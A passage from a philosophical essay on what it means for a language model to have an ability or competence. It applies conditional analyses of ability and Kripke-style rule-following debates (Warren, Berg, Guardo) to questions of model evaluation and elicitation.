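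## Definitions of capability that try to avoid the circle

In a safety evaluation, a model counts as able to do a dangerous task if it succeeds under at least one condition that a user could create. According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work on machine learning think of abilities in general in much the same way, except that they also require the success to be reliable. This gives a simple definition:

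A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at the task.

The background conditions include the prompt, the decoding settings and the software around the model. Under this definition, a model can have an ability that most prompts fail to bring out. The word "reliably" excludes lucky successes like those of UNIFORM, which outputs random text, but it doesn't exclude models that succeed reliably for the wrong reasons.

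### Success by coincidence

Suppose a model outputs 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. Harding and Sharadin point out that this answer is no evidence that the model can add if the prompt began by telling it to output 57 whatever the question. Nor is it evidence if the prompt asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened to output 57.

A similar trick works for every sum, not just for single answers. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy, so an evaluator could write a program that calculates each sum and tells the model to output the result. A model that can only copy numbers would then give the right answer every time, and by the simple definition it can add.

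Success can also be a coincidence that nobody arranged. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He gets every vase right, but only because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. They compare this to the language model BERT, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others. BERT relied largely on simple rules, such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words, and its accuracy fell on examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

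A shortcut works by coincidence only if it could fail at the task. If Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, Harding and Sharadin would accept that he can detect forgeries. If he had memorized only some, and an auctioneer showed him only those, he would have the ability in that job but not in general.

### The conditional analysis

Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have held that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to models:

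A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at the task.

They call the part after "if" trying, without claiming that models have intentions. In their view, a good explanation of an output predicts what the output would have been if the input had been different. They therefore count an output as directed at a task if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters, but writing "plus" instead of "+" does not. The table shows the expected results for the three prompts.

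| Prompt for 23 + 34 | With 24 instead of 23 | With "plus" instead of "+" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Told to output 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Told to output a random number | Perhaps 52 | Perhaps 59 | No |

The output does not have to be right, so a model can try to add and fail. An evaluation then has five steps:

1. Decide how to measure the ability, and generate many questions.
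2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Put every question to the model and record its output.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it lacks the ability.

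This test deals well with some of the prompts that gave away answers. When prompted with the odd words that AutoPrompt found, BERT answered "jazz" for nearly every musician. Changing the musician's name made almost no difference, so an evaluator would discard most of those answers instead of counting the right ones as knowledge. In the car wash case, a relevant change would be to ask about buying a gift card instead. Jo did not ask about that, so an evaluator can't apply the test to those successes.

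Harding and Sharadin also separate two ways elicitation can help. They suggest that worked examples in a prompt get a model to try the right task, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often.

### What the evaluator already has to know

To apply the analysis to addition, an evaluator needs to know the correct sums, both to define success and to decide which changes to the prompt matter. Harding and Sharadin describe a relevant change as one that alters the question inside the prompt. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 alters the question, but a perfect adder would still answer 57. Taken literally, the test would count the adder as not trying to add. So the evaluator has to exclude such changes, and can recognize them only by adding the numbers.

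For the claim that a model can add, this is harmless, because the correct sums don't depend on the model's outputs.

Smith, who forgets to carry, answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. He answers 27 if we change the question to 19 + 18, and still answers 28 if we only reword the original question. By the test, he is trying to add and failing. But we could run the same test for a different task, adding without carrying. The same changes to the question would matter and Smith would give the same answers, but 28 would be correct. The test gives us no reason to prefer one description of Smith to the other, which is a problem for the claim that a model means addition.

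Harding and Sharadin's underlying idea is that the better explanation is the one that predicts more. This gives a reason to choose between the descriptions, but it favors the wrong one, which is Kripke's error objection again. Smith answers 28, as addition without carrying predicts, while addition predicts 38.

They acknowledge that behavioral tests cannot distinguish between two abilities that always produce the same behavior, and that behavior never settles which explanation is best. They recommend also looking inside the model, which can reveal how it reaches its answers but, as with the lookahead method of adding, doesn't determine which answers are mistakes. None of this refutes their account, which is about abilities and takes the task as given.

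### What discarding answers does to the score

The fourth step creates a difficulty even for claims about ability, because some wrong answers look like answers to a different question. A model that computes quus answers 5 when asked for 68 + 57, and it still answers 5 if the evaluator replaces 68 with any other number, so the evaluator discards this answer. The evaluator discards many other sums with large numbers for the same reason but keeps the sums of numbers below 57, all of which the model gets right. The model may then pass as able to add. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, which would probably prevent this mistake, but they don't say how narrow is too narrow.

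The dispute about grammar shows how much can depend on this. The model davinci3 was right about 95 percent of the grammatical sentences and 17 percent of the ungrammatical ones, mostly because it kept answering "yes". Suppose the sentences had come in pairs that differed in a single error, and that the two answers in a pair were independent of each other:

both right: 0.95 × 0.17 ≈ 0.16

both wrong: 0.05 × 0.83 ≈ 0.04

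same answer to both: about 0.80

Whether a sentence contains an error matters to the task, so an evaluator would discard the pairs in which adding an error didn't change the model's answer. The model is right about 80 percent of the time on the remaining pairs, compared with 56 percent before. Hu and colleagues could say that the repeated "yes" was never an attempt to judge grammar. Dentella and colleagues could say that a model that can't detect the error would be expected to answer "yes". Both explanations predict the same output on a yes-or-no question. Fixing the test in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing it by the score, but it does not remove this ambiguity.

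An opposite problem arises if a model never tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine training after which no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but they think we would want to say it had lost the ability. They suggest also requiring that the model have a practically available action by which it would succeed. An action is more available the more probable the corresponding text is. This is sensible, but the evaluator then has to decide how probable the text must be, much as pass@k requires choosing a number of attempts.

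### Failures that come from other parts

Millière and Rathkopf define competence by what a system can do under ideal conditions, but some of the impairments that these conditions exclude are hard to recognize from behavior. They therefore propose asking whether the cause of a model's failure lies in the parts and operations that explain its successes. If the cause lies in parts that contribute nothing when the model succeeds, the failure does not count against its competence.

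Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is a small network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers found that such a network can learn a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it memorized earlier interfere. Its accuracy on new sums improves later in training, once the memorized answers have faded. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a network can have a competence before its scores show it. This seems right, since the network already contains the general method and the memorized answers that interfere are separate from it.

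The test also gives a clear result for models that add by looking one column ahead. The same mechanism explains both their successes and failures, so the failures count against their competence. An evaluator can conclude this without searching for the prompt with the highest score.

The test works less well when a model misreads the numbers, as GPT-5 may do when their length is not divisible by three. Reading the numbers contributes to every correct sum, so by this test, misreading them shows a lack of competence in addition. But most people would say that reading numbers is separate from adding them, just as poor eyesight is separate from being bad at arithmetic. To separate the two, the evaluator has to decide which of the contributing parts belong to the ability.

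Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute that depends on such a decision. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting letters, which is unrelated to seeing analogies and which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible, and add that people can look back at the scrambled alphabet while they work. A critic could answer that keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of seeing this analogy, and knowing which parts of the network failed would not settle that disagreement.

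A researcher looking for the parts that explain a network's successes also needs a prior standard for which outputs are successes. Arithmetic provides one if the question is whether the network can add, but not if the question is which function the network follows. If the standard is clock addition, the general method works correctly and the memorized answers interfere with it. But the network never fails, and nothing interferes, if the standard is the function that matches its actual outputs at that stage. The parts and their causal relations are the same under both standards.

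Millière and Rathkopf also require competence to be general. In their view, a model that relied on a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new sums. A model with a general method would be competent, even if people never add that way. This requirement is a good reason to reject ⊕, which is defined partly by a record of one model's outputs. But it doesn't help with Smith, because adding without carrying is as general as adding with it.

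### Normal conditions

The philosopher Crispin Wright has examined the idea that in some areas, what people judge under the best conditions determines what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the view that a person's best judgment about what they intend settles what they intend. Wright requires any theory of this kind to describe the best conditions in substantial terms, and not just as whatever it takes to be right. People trivially judge correctly when they have whatever it takes to judge correctly. This is true even of the weight of dinosaurs, which nobody thinks our judgments determine.

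The condition "in daylight, with ordinary eyesight" meets Wright's demand when the judgments are about color, and "with a pencil and plenty of time" meets it when they are about sums. The condition "under the elicitation that gives the highest score" does not meet it if the score is the only thing that identifies the elicitation.

Jared Warren tried to meet a demand of this sort in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), whose title uses philosophers' nickname for Kripke's version of Wittgenstein. He argues that someone means addition by "+" if they are disposed to answer with the sum, provided the disposition satisfies three conditions, which Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sets out as follows:

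- The situations are normal, which means that nothing inside or outside the speaker interferes with their general cognitive functioning.
- The disposition is general, so the speaker gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of these situations.
- The answer is stable, meaning that the share of other answers approaches zero as the speaker keeps repeating the calculation.

Someone who is drunk or exhausted is not in a normal situation. Warren defines interference by the circumstances in which human cognition evolved, without mentioning sums or meanings. Oxygen affects how people think, but it doesn't interfere, because our ancestors' brains developed in air that contained it.

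Warren also needs an answer for numbers so long that a speaker would die before finishing the sum. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains Warren's solution with the sum of 714,231,723,055,439 and 231,135,230,349,825. A very slow adder might never reach the end, but would still be disposed to add 9 and 5, then 3, 2 and the carried 1, and so on for each column. Warren calls these small dispositions together a composite disposition to give the whole sum. Mohsenvand's small model, which adds one column at a time, has something similar.

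### Errors that remain in normal conditions

Berg argues that Warren's conditions let in the wrong functions and cannot account for some errors. One of his examples is a function whose answer to 68 + 57 depends on the number of the try. The answer is 5 on every prime-numbered try and 125 on all the others. A speaker who always answers 125 departs from this function on every prime-numbered try. But primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers and only 168 of the first 1,000, and their share keeps falling toward zero. Her answers therefore count as stable for this function as well as for addition.

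Warren could reply that addition fits her answers with no exceptions. But if we choose the function with the fewest exceptions, then for anyone who occasionally slips, we will choose a function made to include the slips. A better reply may be David Lewis's suggestion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that some functions are more natural than others and therefore more eligible to be what a speaker means. Quus is less natural than addition because its definition has to switch from one rule to another, and the function with the primes has the same defect. Boghossian doubts that Lewis's notion of naturalness, which Lewis applied to properties, extends to mathematical functions. Even if it does, it doesn't help with Smith, because a rule that leaves out carrying is no more contrived than one that includes it.

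Another of Berg's cases is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms". She does so on clear days, when sober, and every time someone asks. Warren's conditions seem to imply that by "elm" she means "elm or beech", and that she is never wrong to call a beech an elm. Yet she knows elms and beeches are different trees, and if a botanist corrected her, she would say she had made a mistake.

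One reply is that, since she accepts correction, she is also disposed to defer to people who know more, and this disposition could override her first answers. Berg objects that other people would then set the standard, so her own dispositions would no longer determine what she means. This objection is not quite decisive, because the disposition to defer is hers, like that of the cashier who would accept the till's figure over her own. But what botanists themselves mean by "elm" can't depend on deferring to botanists, so the reply leaves the question open for at least some speakers.

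Berg's main objection concerns Warren's concession that people may sometimes make errors even in normal situations, because "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg asks what makes those answers errors. If dispositions in normal situations determine the meaning of a word, there seems to be nothing for them to get wrong. Warren can account for rare slips, since he counts only what the speaker does in the overwhelming majority of cases, but that answer doesn't cover an error the speaker makes every time.

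The same is true of models. Some of the trained models in Yang's study gave the same wrong answer to a problem attempt after attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended driving to the car wash in its first 20 trials. Those answers are about as general as answers can be. Whether they are stable depends partly on the decoding settings, which the evaluator chooses, even though stability was supposed to be a fact about the speaker. With greedy decoding, the model always gives the same answer, so every answer is perfectly stable. At a temperature of 1, a model that has a 10 percent chance of giving some other answer will keep doing so about 10 percent of the time.

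### Why these dispositions and not others?

Guardo raises an objection that would stand even if Warren had solved the problem of error. Suppose some of a speaker's dispositions match addition perfectly. She also has others, such as a disposition to give wrong answers when drunk, and she has them just as much as the sober ones. Guardo asks why only the matching dispositions should determine what she means. He calls this the Privilege Argument and credits its basic idea to Boghossian and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. In his view, Warren has shown at most that if dispositions in normal situations determine correct use, we are not hopelessly wrong about what most of our words mean. Warren has not shown that those dispositions do determine correct use.

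Guardo considers three accounts of which dispositions are privileged. One is that they are those that lead to the right answer. This is the familiar circle, because on this theory the privileged dispositions determine which answer is right.

A second answer is that the privileged dispositions are those for ideal conditions. Guardo replies that "ideal" can be spelled out in more than one way. If it means giving the speaker a larger brain, that would only give her a new disposition. If it means giving her a lifetime supply of paper and pencils, she already has dispositions for that case, but some people would go on making the same mistakes on paper. If a theorist found a third version that avoided both problems, but preferred it to the paper and pencils because it matches addition, the account would be circular again.

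The last answer privileges the dispositions speakers have under standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. Guardo sees no reason why the conditions being usual should make an answer correct. He also objects that a composite disposition is not really a disposition, just as buying the bricks for a house is not buying the house. If a speaker has an actual disposition to get a long sum wrong, it is unclear why a collection of smaller dispositions should outweigh it.

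Guardo thinks his request is an ordinary one. Neuroscientists who say that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex can point to patients with injuries there and to brain scans, and he wants a comparable reason for singling out Warren's dispositions.

Warren's side can partly justify tying meaning to normal situations. We accept a theory that identifies one thing with another according to how much it explains. Guardo allows a dispositional theory to treat the correctness of 125 as the answer to 68 + 57 as a fact to be explained, so long as the theory implies it and does not assume it. Warren describes normal situations in terms of things like sobriety and rest, and he uses the same description for "horse" and "red" as for "plus". If this one description yielded the right meaning for thousands of words, normal situations would probably have something to do with meaning. An independent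 reason to favor them is that we judge what a heart does by how it works when nothing interferes, and Guardo agrees that history can determine what something's function is.

This is a good argument for privileging sober answers over drunk ones, but a much weaker one for choosing between addition and a function that differs from it only for enormous numbers. Evolution cannot have favored brains that add over brains that compute such a function, because our ancestors never had to deal with those numbers. This argument also doesn't explain why a systematic mistake made in normal situations is a mistake.

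An evaluator who says that a model can add has an easy answer to Guardo. The evaluator favors certain conditions because they produce correct sums, which someone wants. That reason would be circular in a theory of meaning, but here it only states the evaluator's interest. Another evaluator may be interested in what the model does for ordinary users and favor different conditions, and the two need not disagree.

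An evaluator who wants to know what a model means or believes needs more than this, and could borrow Warren's approach. A model's training is the nearest thing it has to an evolutionary history. Normal conditions might then be those in which the training shaped the model, which an evaluator can describe without knowing any right answers. But current models are trained to predict text, imitate good replies and solve problems with checked answers, and each kind of training suggests different normal conditions. These conditions also don't determine how the model's rule continues for sums longer than any in the training.

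Most importantly, normal conditions may not be the ones that produce the highest scores. A bare question about a car wash is probably closer to what people normally send a chatbot than a form with four headings is. If so, Warren's approach would give more reason to treat the recommendation to walk as Claude Sonnet 4.5's own answer, and best elicitation would be the wrong way to find it.

One could also give up the idea that dispositions must determine which answers are correct. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes treating meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for a speaker alone, as the stability of that speaker's dispositions. Such a view does not have to single out some dispositions as the source of correctness, so Guardo's question is no longer a problem for it. Applied to a model, it would let us say which answers the model gives consistently and where they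 agree with ours, but not that the model knew the right answer all along when it gave a wrong one.
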